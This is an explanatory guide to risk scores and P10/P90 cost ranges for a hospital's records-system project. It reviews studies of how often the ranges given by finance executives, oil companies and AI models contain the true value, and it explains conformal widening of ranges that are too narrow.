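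A second test is closer to a residual score. Models forecast new infections in simulated epidemics if 25%, 50% or 90% of people received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question were more accurate than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were generally more accurate than less capable ones. Errors were largest at 25% coverage and smallest at 90%, perhaps because widespread vaccination leaves fewer infections to misjudge. The pattern is still a reason for caution when models estimate the effect of project controls, which are often only partly effective.

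Lee and colleagues also asked for forecasts without a vaccine. Only seven of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report. Where a reliable formula exists, an assistant should use it instead of making its own estimate.

Residual likelihoods are often small, and the models had trouble estimating small chances. For rare events in a city simulator, the true chance averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Lee and colleagues had picked these questions because the events were rare, which makes any unsure forecaster appear to overestimate. More capable models overestimated less. The hospital group's grid would not show such errors, because 1.5% and 15% are both in band 1. For a £10m loss, those two chances give expected losses of £0.15m and £1.5m.

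Asking about several versions of a control can expose inconsistent estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), human experts estimated a steadily higher risk from ransomware as the attacker's AI model became able to solve harder tasks. Estimates from experts simulated by a language model didn't always rise. The hospital group could ask the assistant for the chance of delay with no trial, with a trial on one ward's data and with a full trial. If the assistant gives a higher chance of delay for the full trial than for the one-ward trial, it should explain why or revise its figures.

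### Keeping the numbers behind the score

The hospital group can keep using its grid in meetings and store the estimates that the grid is based on. For the late go-live, the assistant's likelihood estimates ranged from 20% to 45% across repeated runs, and the impact range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile (P10 to P90).

| | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 30% | £1.0m |
| Range | 20% to 45% | £0.33m to £3.0m |
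| Band for the estimate | 2 | 2 |
| Bands covered by the range | 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |

A spreadsheet formula should then look up the band numbers and multiply them. The score here is 4, but the ranges allow anything from 2 (2 × 1) to 6 (3 × 2). Both ranges cross a band boundary, so the formula should flag the entry. If most entries in the register are flagged, the group should start with those whose colour could change, such as this one, which could turn from green to yellow. The planned calls to the supplier's other customers would help, because a revised likelihood of 50% would raise the score to 6, while 20% would leave it at 4.

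*A Human-LLM Teaming Framework for Privacy Risk Analysis* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. The model proposes likelihood and severity values with evidence, then applies fixed rules to turn them into a risk level, and a human expert makes the final judgement. The hospital group should use its formula, not the model, to calculate the risk level.

The group should also store the condition that a residual score depends on, such as "if the trial transfer takes place by 15 December". Otherwise, nobody will know to revise the 15% when the supplier cancels the trial.

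Storing the numbers also makes it possible to see changes that are too small to alter the colour. In an engineering register that Marchetti and colleagues converted, planned action cut the likelihood score for late turbine parts from 4 to 2, but the risk stayed "medium". Within each colour, the group can sort risks by expected loss, which would put the £0.93m computer failure above the £0.23m training overrun.

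Stored likelihoods also let the group check its calibration. If 38 of 100 risks rated at 30% occur, that is some evidence that the estimates were too low. If the register stored only scores, the same result would look fine, because 30% and 38% are both in band 2.

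## P10/P90 ranges: what they claim and how they are scored

The hospital group's percentiles for the cost of a late go-live are a P10 of £0.33m, a P50 of £1.0m and a P90 of £3.0m. The number in each name is the percentage chance that the cost falls below that value, so the P10 and P90 form an 80% range.

As with a single probability, one result can't show whether the range was right. If an assistant gives the group 100 such ranges, for anything from staff costs to delivery times, about 80 should contain the true value. About ten true values should fall below their range and about ten above. If the outcomes are unrelated, luck will typically move the count of 80 up or down by about four.

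### Two opposite conventions

In the oil and gas industry, the P90 is often the low figure. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018) defines percentiles by the chance that a project will yield at least a given amount. Its low estimate is the P90 because there should be at least a 90% chance of recovering that much or more. That makes sense for reserves, where people want to know how much oil they can count on.

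| Convention | Low figure | Middle figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of falling below (the hospital group's) | P10 | P50 | P90 |
| Chance of equalling or exceeding (petroleum reserves) | P90 | P50 | P10 |

Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues (2020) present both conventions on one page of *Production Forecasting*, a study of Norwegian oil fields. They quote official reporting rules in which the P10 is the high estimate, and explain in a footnote that their own P10 is the low one.

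An assistant could pick up either convention from its training data or a document in the project folder. If it labels £0.33m as the P90 and the finance director sets the contingency fund at the P90, the fund will be too small for 90% of slips. A spreadsheet can catch both a reversed convention and plain confusion by checking that the P10 is below the P50 and the P50 below the P90. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) studied 1,147 people and found that some gave their percentiles in reverse order. The safest label is a full sentence, such as "There is a 1-in-10 chance that the cost will be more than £3.0m."

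### Worst cases and averages

An 80% range is narrower than the span from best case to worst case. One slip in ten should cost more than £3.0m, so £3.0m is not the worst case. "Worst case" has no agreed probability. One manager may mean a 1-in-20 cost and another the largest cost anyone can imagine, so nobody can say how often a span from best to worst case should contain the actual cost. Early Norwegian rules called for low and high estimates from oil companies but did not specify a probability, so Bratvold and colleagues had to assume that the companies meant the P10 and P90.

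People also confuse a range for one outcome with a confidence interval for an average, which is usually much narrower. Suppose the hospital group had cost records from 100 slips like its own, and the costs followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for amounts with a long upper tail. The average cost would be about £1.44m, with an 80% confidence interval of about £1.25m to £1.64m. Only about one slip in nine would have a cost inside that interval. More records would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the cost of the next slip more predictable. The finance director has to pay for one project, so needs the range for a single slip, £0.33m to £3.0m.

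### Budgets set at a percentile

A budget set at the P50 should run out half the time, and one set at the P80 should run out one time in five. The P80 budget means fewer emergency funding requests but ties up more money in advance.

Different users can need different points on the same range. SPE notes that lenders may require a conservative, low estimate of an oil project's output, while companies generally justify the project with the best estimate. Its rules don't allow a company to call a project commercial on the high estimate alone.

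A budget percentile also needs a stated condition. The hospital group's £1.0m is the P50 only if go-live slips. Over all outcomes, the cost has a 15% chance of exceeding £1.0m (30% × 50%), so that figure is the P85. Under a policy of funding at the P80, the project would get less than £1.0m if the finance department counts all outcomes, and more if it counts only slips.

P50 budgets can also leave an organisation that pays for many projects short of money. If ten projects slip and each has £1.0m set aside, the organisation has £10m to cover them. With the lognormal costs above, the ten slips would cost £14.4m on average, because the expensive ones exceed £1.0m by more than the cheap ones fall short of it.

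Under a directive written for the previous edition of its project policy, NASA planned and budgeted projects at a 70% "joint confidence level" unless the responsible official approved another figure. Anyone who chose a lower figure had to record the reason. The joint confidence level is the probability that a project will meet both its budget and its deadline, not a rating of the evidence.

A project is less likely to meet both its budget and its deadline than to meet either one. If it has an 80% chance of meeting each, and the two are independent, its chance of meeting both is 64%. Delays usually cost money, so projects that finish on time also tend to stay within budget, which would put the true figure between 64% and 80%.

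GAO's *NASA* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, describes how NASA divides a project's money. The project manager controls the reserves included in an agreement with the agency. NASA publicly commits to a higher amount, and headquarters can hold the difference and release it if the project needs more. The agency can then plan for a high cost without giving the manager the whole sum at the start.

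NASA's budgets still seem to have been too low. An earlier GAO report found that 23 of the 53 major projects that had completed development or reached its final phase since 2009, or 43%, exceeded their baseline development costs by 15% or more. If all 53 baselines had been sound 70% estimates, no more than about 30% of projects should have overrun by any amount. This is only a rough test, because NASA may not have set every baseline at that level.

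A percentile also does not show how large an overrun could be. In the 2026 audit, the Orion crew capsule accounted for almost three-quarters of the $4.7bn in cumulative overruns among the 18 projects in development.

### Coverage and the Winkler score

The simplest test of a set of ranges is coverage, the share that contained the true value. Coverage for 80% ranges should be close to 80%, but a fair test needs many ranges. With only ten, a well-calibrated forecaster has about a 12% chance of capturing the true value in six or fewer.

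A useful range must also be sharp, meaning narrow, because coverage on its own is easy to game. A range of £0 to £1bn will contain the cost of any slip, but it doesn't help the finance director. A forecaster could even reach exactly 80% coverage by giving that range four times out of five and, the fifth time, one so narrow that it is almost certain to miss.

The Winkler interval score, which dates from 1972, combines the two requirements. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, used a version of it to test language models, none of which reached the coverage they were asked for. The score for one range is:

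score = width + (2/α) × miss

The miss is the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the range, or zero if the range contains it. α, the chance that the true value falls outside the range, is 0.2 for an 80% range, so each £1m of miss adds 10 points to the score. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a second assistant gives the hospital group a wider range of £0.2m to £5.0m. The scores depend on what the slip ends up costing:

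| True cost | Score for £0.33m–£3.0m | Score for £0.2m–£5.0m |
|---|---|---|
| £1.5m | 2.67 | 4.8 |
| £3.1m | 2.67 + 10 × 0.1 = 3.67 | 4.8 |
| £4.0m | 2.67 + 10 × 1.0 = 12.67 | 4.8 |
| £6.0m | 2.67 + 10 × 3.0 = 32.67 | 4.8 + 10 × 1.0 = 14.8 |

The narrow range wins at any cost below about £3.21m, even just outside its upper end. Above that, the wide range wins.

The score rewards honesty because the penalty for a miss balances the penalty for width. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the top of an 80% range by £0.1m. The extra width always adds 0.1 to the score, but if the true cost is above the new top, the smaller miss takes off 1.0. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score if the forecaster thinks the chance of a cost above it is more than 10%, and lowering it helps if that chance is less than 10%. The best top is the forecaster's own P90, and by the same reasoning the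 best bottom is their P10.

For any other range, the best limits leave a chance of α/2 below the range and α/2 above it. Statisticians call this score "proper" because forecasters can expect their best result when they report what they believe.

A single outcome can still give the worse forecaster the better score, as the £4m cost does if the group's percentiles are correct. Over many slips with the lognormal costs described earlier, the narrow range's score would average about 4.6 and the wide range's about 5.5.

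The score is in the units of the forecast, so a £500m building project would outweigh a £1m training budget in any average. Qin and Andriushchenko avoid this by taking logarithms of the limits and the true value before scoring, so that missing by a factor of two counts the same at any scale. This doesn't work when the true value is zero, because zero has no logarithm. The hospital group could use the method for the cost of a slip but not for the cost over all outcomes, which is most likely to be zero.

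### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

The largest of these tests of professionals' ranges comes from finance. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed ten years of quarterly surveys in which senior US finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500 share index. They gave an expected return, a low figure that the actual return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added surveys up to 2017.

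Bratvold and colleagues did a similar test for oil, comparing companies' production forecasts at the final investment decision with what the fields produced in their first four years. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) extended the work to 71 fields.

| Forecasters | Sample | Coverage of 80% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| US finance executives, 2001–2011 | 13,346 forecasts | 36% |
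| US finance executives, from late 2011 | 24 further surveys | 24% |
| Oil companies in Norway, first four years of output | 32 fields | 31% |
| Oil companies in Norway, first two years of output | Data set of 71 fields | About 25% |

The finance sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because everyone in a given survey was forecasting the same return. None of the 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 gave a range that contained the next year's return, and a few such years pull down the average coverage. Usually only 5% to 8% of those invited responded. But the ranges were plainly too narrow. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the gap between the P10 and P90 of actual past returns was 42.2 points. Even in the calmest quarters, coverage reached only 59%.

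Executives also do not manage a share index as they do a project, but Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were overconfident about the market tended to be overconfident about their own firms' projects.

The executives' central forecasts were good. Boutros and colleagues report that forecasts and returns both averaged about 5%. Learning to trust someone's P50 therefore gives a finance director no particular reason to trust their P10 and P90.

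The oil companies' forecasts were also too high. Of the 32 fields, 59% produced less than the P10 and only about 10% produced more than the P90. Bratvold and colleagues had already removed the effect of late starts, so the full record was worse. They also had to fit distributions to combine yearly forecasts into a four-year range, which makes the exact figures uncertain. Optimism doesn't explain all of the problem, though. When Nesvold and Bratvold shifted the forecasts down to correct for it, about the same share of outcomes fell inside the ranges, because fewer fields fell below the P10 but more rose above the P90.

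These results set a low bar for AI models. An assistant whose 80% ranges contained the truth 60% of the time would still be overconfident, but its coverage would be well above either group's. Only a test on the same questions could show which was better, because some quantities are much harder to forecast than others.

### Feedback, training and past records

Feedback helped the finance executives only a little. Boutros and colleagues followed repeat participants, who widened their next range after a miss by an average of 2 percentage points, from a starting width of about 12. At that rate, it would take about 14 misses to reach the width of about 40 points implied by past returns. But the adjustment shrank with experience, from 3 points after the first miss to nothing by the ninth. Those who were most overconfident at the start adjusted least.

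The oil forecasts did not improve overall in 22 years, even though companies increasingly used probability models. Bratvold and colleagues contrast this with weather forecasting, where seven-day forecasts became as accurate as five-day ones had been 22 years earlier. The oil industry, they say, put far less effort into checking its forecasts than into producing them. They also suspect that some of the optimism was deliberate, because forecasts tended to be more optimistic after periods of low oil prices, when a project needs higher output to win approval. Feedback on accuracy won't correct forecasts inflated to get projects funded.

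JPT's *Industry Needs Re-Education in Uncertainty Assessment* cites E. C. Capen's 1976 paper on the difficulty of assessing uncertainty and concludes that the industry still doesn't know how to do it reliably. More than 53,000 papers in the industry's main technical database mention "uncertainty" or "risk".

It is less clear whether training would help, because the Good Judgment Project showed a benefit from an hour's training for the probabilities of events, not for ranges.

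Choosing better forecasters may be more promising. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people who gave accurate percentiles in the first survey tended to do so again in the fifth, with a correlation of 0.58. When people instead divided 100% among set bands of values, the correlation was only 0.26. An organisation that asks for percentiles and keeps the results could therefore learn fairly quickly whose ranges to give more weight. The study measured overall accuracy, so a high-ranking forecaster's ranges could still be too narrow.

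Forecasts based on past records can also be more accurate than expert judgement. Nesvold and Bratvold built a forecast from the production histories of abandoned fields, with no knowledge of the new field's geology, and it outperformed the companies' own forecasts. They also tested whether models could use 16 features, such as a field's size and the complexity of its reservoir, to predict which forecasts would be biased, and none could. This weakens the usual defence that a particular project went wrong for reasons specific to it.

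The hospital group can apply the same method to the supplier's 20 earlier installations, once it has checked that the list is complete. The P90 for the delay would lie just below the two longest delays. If the programme director or the assistant proposes a lower P90, the register should record what makes this project different.

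## How often AI models' ranges contain the true value

The hospital group's assistant gave an 80% range of £0.33m to £3.0m for the cost of a late go-live. In most tests of AI models, such ranges contain the true value less often than the stated percentage. The gap depends on the kind of question, the wording of the request and the information the model has.

### What the tests found

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 questions that call for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. In this test, called FermiEval, each answer is a power of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and so are both ends of the range a model gives. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

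Coverage was lower still in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of Americans have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Many questions concerned small subgroups, for which a model is unlikely to have seen a published figure. The 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

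Models did better at forecasting news events. QuantSightBench, the test by Qin and Andriushchenko, has 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage in million ounces. The answers became known after the models' training data ended, and the models could search about 320,000 news articles. Each of the 11 models had to give ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the true value, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%.

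The test closest to the hospital group's work uses much newer models. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulated a food delivery company with 235 tables of business records. Models had to find the relevant records, then forecast figures such as the next month's courier pay. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 44.8% of the time. That is better than the 36% for finance executives' ranges, though the executives were forecasting something else.

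A simple forecast that used the latest monthly figure, with a range based on earlier monthly changes, did better than the models outside December. Its range contained the true value in 21 of 32 cases (66%), compared with 44.7% for the models. In December, a holiday rise made the latest figure a poor guide, and the simple range contained the true value in only 15 of 44 cases (34%), compared with 43.2% for the models. The scoring rule doesn't explain the models' narrow ranges, because an honest range would have earned the best expected score about 97% of the time.

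Argo-Bench's result comes from 4,553 ranges, but these cover fewer than 100 separate outcomes because many versions of the models forecast the same figures. One surprise in the simulated company could make most of those forecasts miss. The 44.8% figure also combines results from weak and strong models.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) found that AI models' P10 to P90 ranges contained the true value about 80% of the time, as they should. Vivalt gave six models the published plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for the size of each effect. The models had no search tools, and the results came out after their training data ended. They gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict. The main sample has 1,459 questions but only 36 papers, so it too contains fewer independent tests than questions.

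| Test | Published | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | October 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, plus three small open models |
| Hobor and colleagues | April 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-Reasoner, DeepSeek-Chat |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | April 2026 | 11, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 |
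| Tomitsuka and colleagues | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Vivalt | November 2026 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 |

### Why the figures differ so much

The tests asked for different levels, so their coverage figures aren't directly comparable. One way round this is to ask how much wider the ranges needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle and a 60% range extends 0.84. An "80%" range that contains the truth only 60% of the time therefore needs to be 1.28 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.5, times as wide. The same calculation for each test gives:

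| Test | Level asked | Coverage found | Width needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | about 65% | 2.8 |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44% | 3.4 to 17 |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Tomitsuka and colleagues | 80% | 44.8% | 2.2 |
| Vivalt | 80% | about 80% | about 1 |

The multiples are rough, because extreme misses are more common than a bell curve implies and some ranges are off-centre. They still change how the results rank. FermiEval's ranges contained the true value more often than Argo-Bench's (65% compared with 44.8%), but they needed more widening.

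Coverage also varies with the size of the true value. In QuantSightBench, most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. Large numbers may be harder to judge, or those questions may have been harder for other reasons. The hospital group can ask for costs in millions of pounds to keep the numbers small, but nobody has shown that this would help. It should also check the units of every answer. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had to drop one small model from its main comparison because that model kept getting units wrong.

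Reasonable ranges may be easier to set for economic trials because most effects are small. A forecaster who always guessed zero would typically be wrong by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations of the outcome. A model can therefore base its range on the usual size of such effects, even with little information about the particular trial.

The wording of the request may also matter. Hobor and colleagues asked for "a 95% confidence interval", which for a survey percentage usually means the sampling error, often just a few points. A model that read the phrase this way would give a narrow range even if it was guessing the percentage. The paper did not test this. FermiEval used the same term, while Vivalt told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and chance variation in the trial's sample.

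*OpenEstimate* gives this explanation some indirect support. It drew on two of the same data sources as Hobor and colleagues, but asked models for a full distribution and told them to express uncertainty about the true population figure. The models' distributions were too narrow for health statistics and company finance, but too wide for wages. The questions and models also differed, so wording is only one possible reason for the better result.

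More information sometimes helps. In QuantSightBench, a background paragraph generally improved coverage, and a search tool helped the weaker open models most. Stronger models gained less, and coverage for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly lower with search than with the paragraph alone. Hobor and colleagues tested web search on a small set of questions, and it made the estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error more than doubled, while GPT-5.2's fell by about half, though that drop could have been chance.

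A model working from a company's own records can also read the wrong record or measure the wrong quantity. Tomitsuka and colleagues found that this happened in many failed Argo-Bench runs that used sound methods. If the hospital group's assistant forecast only the licence fee for the old system and left out the cost of the staff who run it, the range could be perfectly calibrated for licence fees and still miss the cost the finance director has to pay.

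### Naming the level in the prompt

The cheapest improvement is to say what the range should mean. Qin and Andriushchenko compared prompts that asked for a 90% range with prompts that asked for a range but gave no level:

| Model | Coverage, no level given | Coverage, 90% requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.0% | 73.6% |

The models' interval scores, which penalise both width and misses, also improved by about 35%, so the extra width was worthwhile. Both models' ranges still contained the true value well under 90% of the time.

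The hospital group shouldn't expect more extreme percentiles to be as reliable as the P10 and P90. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, the models widened their ranges as the level rose, but not by enough, so the gap between stated and actual coverage grew. In FermiEval, the requested level made almost no difference to coverage. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true value 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

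### Whether more reasoning helps

Many models have a setting that controls how long they reason before answering. Qin and Andriushchenko report that more reasoning generally improves ranges, while Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit. The QuantSightBench figures, from questions that included a background paragraph, show why these findings differ less than they seem to.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
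|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | Not offered | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |

With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move each figure by a point or two. Only Opus 4.5 shows a large gain, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse at high effort than at low.

Hobor and colleagues tested three of these four models, so a difference in models can't be the whole explanation. The tasks also differed. A model given a background paragraph can reason from it, but a model asked for an obscure health statistic mostly has to rely on recall. Mei and colleagues found a similar split for confidence scores, where extra reasoning helped with science questions but not with obscure facts. Renda and colleagues also asked about population statistics and found that reasoning effort made no important difference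 for o4-mini.

The comparison by Hobor and colleagues is also flawed because it sometimes compares effort levels on different sets of questions. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner used up its allowance before answering and gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions, but at high effort it answered all of them. With the reasoning models pooled, higher effort produced wider ranges but no significant gain in coverage.

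For the hospital group, a higher setting is worth trying when the assistant has a contract and a project plan to work through, but it can't make up for a missing record of past delays.

### A possible cause of narrow ranges

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call the "perception tunnel". Suppose a model has a sound distribution for the answer but, each time someone asks, works from only one slice of it and treats that slice as the whole. The slice falls in a different place each time. If it holds 65% of the probability, then:

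coverage = 65% × stated level

This predicts coverage of about 59%, 62% and 64% for ranges stated at 90%, 95% and 99% confidence. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was close to this, at 63%, 59% and 64%. But a model whose ranges didn't depend on the stated confidence level would produce a similar pattern. The requirement to answer in whole powers of ten may also have kept coverage flat, because a model couldn't widen a range slightly.

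Another result fits the theory better. Before a language model writes each piece of text, it assigns a probability to every candidate. Epstein and colleagues used these probabilities to build ranges for GPT-4o-mini, and coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. The model's internal probabilities therefore reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it wrote. (The new 90% ranges had worse interval scores, however, because the added width cost more than it saved in misses.)

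The theory can also be tested by asking a model the same question repeatedly. If the slice moves each time, the ranges should vary widely, and the 10th percentile of all the P10s and the 90th percentile of all the P90s should together form a good 80% range. Epstein and colleagues prove this mathematically, given their assumptions, but report no experiment that tests it. They left a related method based on repeated answers untested because of its cost.

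Even if the theory is right, it explains only one kind of error. On health questions, the models Hobor and colleagues tested gave a median estimate of 18% when the true median was 40%. Those ranges were too low, and seeing the whole distribution would not fix that because the distribution itself was misplaced.

### Widening ranges by the record of past errors

A user can correct ranges that are too narrow without knowing why. Split conformal prediction needs only a forecaster's past ranges and the actual results. It measures how far the results fell outside those ranges and widens new ranges accordingly.

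Suppose the hospital group has 19 finished projects for which the assistant gave a P10, P50 and P90 before anyone knew the cost. For each project, the group calculates how far the actual cost was from the P50, compared with how far the end of the range was. If the cost was above the P50, the score is:

score = ln(actual cost ÷ P50) ÷ ln(P90 ÷ P50)

If the cost was below the P50, the formula uses the P10 in place of the P90. The logarithms make scores comparable across small and large projects, as they do in QuantSightBench's scoring. A score above 1 means the cost was outside the range. Three invented projects show how this works.

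| Project | P10, P50 and P90 | Actual cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward refurbishment | £0.5m, £1.0m, £2.0m | £1.5m | 0.58 |
| Payroll system | £0.2m, £0.4m, £0.8m | £0.15m | 1.42 |
| Telephone replacement | £0.1m, £0.3m, £0.9m | £1.59m | 1.52 |

The group then sorts all 19 scores from smallest to largest:

0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47, 0.58, 0.66, 0.78, 0.87, 0.96, 1.08, 1.19, 1.30, 1.42, **1.52**, 1.74, 2.10, 2.90

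Eleven scores are below 1, so the "80%" ranges contained the actual cost only 58% of the time. To reach 80%, the group takes the 16th smallest score, which is 1.52. It uses the 16th because a new project's score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places (below the smallest score, between two neighbouring scores or above the largest), and 16 of those places, or 80%, are below the 16th score. In general, the rank is the number of past cases plus one, multiplied by the stated level and rounded up.

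The last step is to stretch the new range by 1.52 on the logarithmic scale:

new upper limit = £1.0m × (3.0 ÷ 1.0)^1.52 = £5.3m

new lower limit = £1.0m × (0.33 ÷ 1.0)^1.52 = £0.19m

The method aims for an 80% chance that the actual cost falls between these limits, but the other 20% may not split evenly above and below them. If the assistant's misses are mostly overruns, the group should correct the upper limit separately. To do this, it would give costs below the P50 a negative score, sort the scores again and use the 18th smallest, because 18 ÷ 20 is 90%.

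Both papers that tested the method report that it worked. Epstein and colleagues measured how many powers of ten each true value fell outside its range, then widened new ranges by the same correction at both ends. Coverage came close to the stated level at every level they tested. The average interval score improved by 25% for 90% ranges and by 59% for 99% ranges, so the better coverage more than made up for the loss of precision.

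Hobor and colleagues scaled each error by the width of the range, as in the hospital group's example but without logarithms. For each combination of model, effort level and data set, they used 30% of the answers to find the correction and the rest to test it. Coverage was close to 95% in most combinations.

However, the corrected ranges were often very wide. The paper describes them as two to five times the original width, but its formula extends the range by two to five full widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide. For an estimate of 20% with a range of 15% to 25%, a correction of 3 would give a range of −10% to 50%. That range may have the right coverage, but it includes impossible values and gives little information about the true figure.

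Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 past cases, but 15 isn't enough for a 95% range, because the rule would require the 16th smallest score and there would be only 15. A 95% range needs at least 19 cases, a 99% range at least 99, and an 80% range at least four. With only four cases, though, the result would depend heavily on luck. Even with 19, the true coverage of the corrected 80% ranges would typically be up to 9 points higher or lower than 80%.

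### When the next risk is unlike the last

The method assumes that past and new cases are "exchangeable", meaning that their order doesn't matter, a condition that Lin and colleagues also set out. Both successful tests came close to meeting this condition by design, because the questions used for the correction came from the same pool as those used to check it. The results show that the method can correct a model's ranges for more questions of the same kind, but not that it would work for next year's projects.

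*Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) shows how coverage can fall when conditions change. The study used conformal prediction, without a language model, to forecast university intake. Ranges calibrated on 2024 data had 89.3% coverage against a target of 90%, but coverage fell to 74.6% in 2025 after a change in regulations. The calm 2024 data had made 2025 look more predictable than it was, so the ranges narrowed by 22% even though the average forecast error rose by 63%.

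The same study shows that good average coverage can hide poor coverage for some cases. When the researchers gave every forecast the same width, overall coverage in 2025 was 83.3%, but it was 92.0% in one fifth of the cases and 65.8% in another fifth.

A hospital group may replace its records system once in a decade or more, so it won't have 19 earlier replacements to learn from. The method can use other kinds of projects if the assistant's errors are similar relative to the widths of its ranges. That assumption may be reasonable for a mix of refurbishments and small software projects. It is less plausible for a rare, large project, especially as QuantSightBench found lower coverage for larger quantities. A new version of the assistant also weakens the assumption, because the old errors came from a different model.

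The past ranges must also be real forecasts, made without access to the outcome. If the group asks today's assistant to forecast a project that finished last year, the assistant may find the final cost in the project folder. Its ranges would then look far better than they will for projects still under way. Leaving out cancelled or unfinished projects could also make the ranges look better, if those were the ones that went badly wrong.

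Knowing what has changed is sometimes more useful than any past record. In one Argo-Bench task, a company had to top up couriers' pay to a legal minimum. The top-ups cost $1.44m in April, when a higher minimum took effect, and models had to forecast the cost for May. The simple range based on past changes, about $0.25m to $2.64m, missed the true figure of $33,266 because the company had cut the hours in which couriers could work. The benchmark's own solution worked out the pay rule and applied it to the planned hours. Its range of −$92,494 to $211,349 contained the true figure.

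To estimate the length of the delay, the hospital group can instead start from the supplier's list of 20 earlier installations. In *OpenEstimate*, most models' estimates were on average no more accurate than an estimate from five randomly chosen records. If the supplier's list is complete, its 20 delays should therefore count for more than the assistant's general knowledge.

No such list exists for the cost of a slip, so a correction based on 19 dissimilar projects is a rough adjustment with no guarantee. It is still easier to defend than leaving the range unchanged if the record shows that the assistant's ranges are usually too narrow. The group should use its own record rather than a multiple from one of these studies, since Lin and colleagues note that the need for recalibration depends on both the model and the data.

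### What a narrow range would cost the hospital group

Suppose the assistant's 80% range for the cost of a slip has only a 60% chance of containing the true cost. If the cost is equally likely to fall above or below the range, the £3.0m reported as the P90 is actually the P80. A fund of that size would be too small for one slip in five, rather than one in ten.

To find the true P90, assume that the costs are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The natural logarithm of 3.0 is 1.10. If £3.0m were the P90, it would be 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation would be 1.10 ÷ 1.28 = 0.86. If it is only the P80, it is 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, and one standard deviation is 1.10 ÷ 0.84 = 1.31. The true P90 is then:

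£1.0m × e^(1.28 × 1.31) = about £5.3m

The table shows how this affects the £2m contingency fund. The last row uses a coverage of 45%, close to the Argo-Bench result.

| True coverage of the "80%" range | True P90 | Chance of passing £2m, given a slip | Chance the fund runs out, with a 30% chance of a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | £3.0m | 21% | 6% |
| 60% | £5.3m | 30% | 9% |
| 45% | £10.5m | 35% | 11% |

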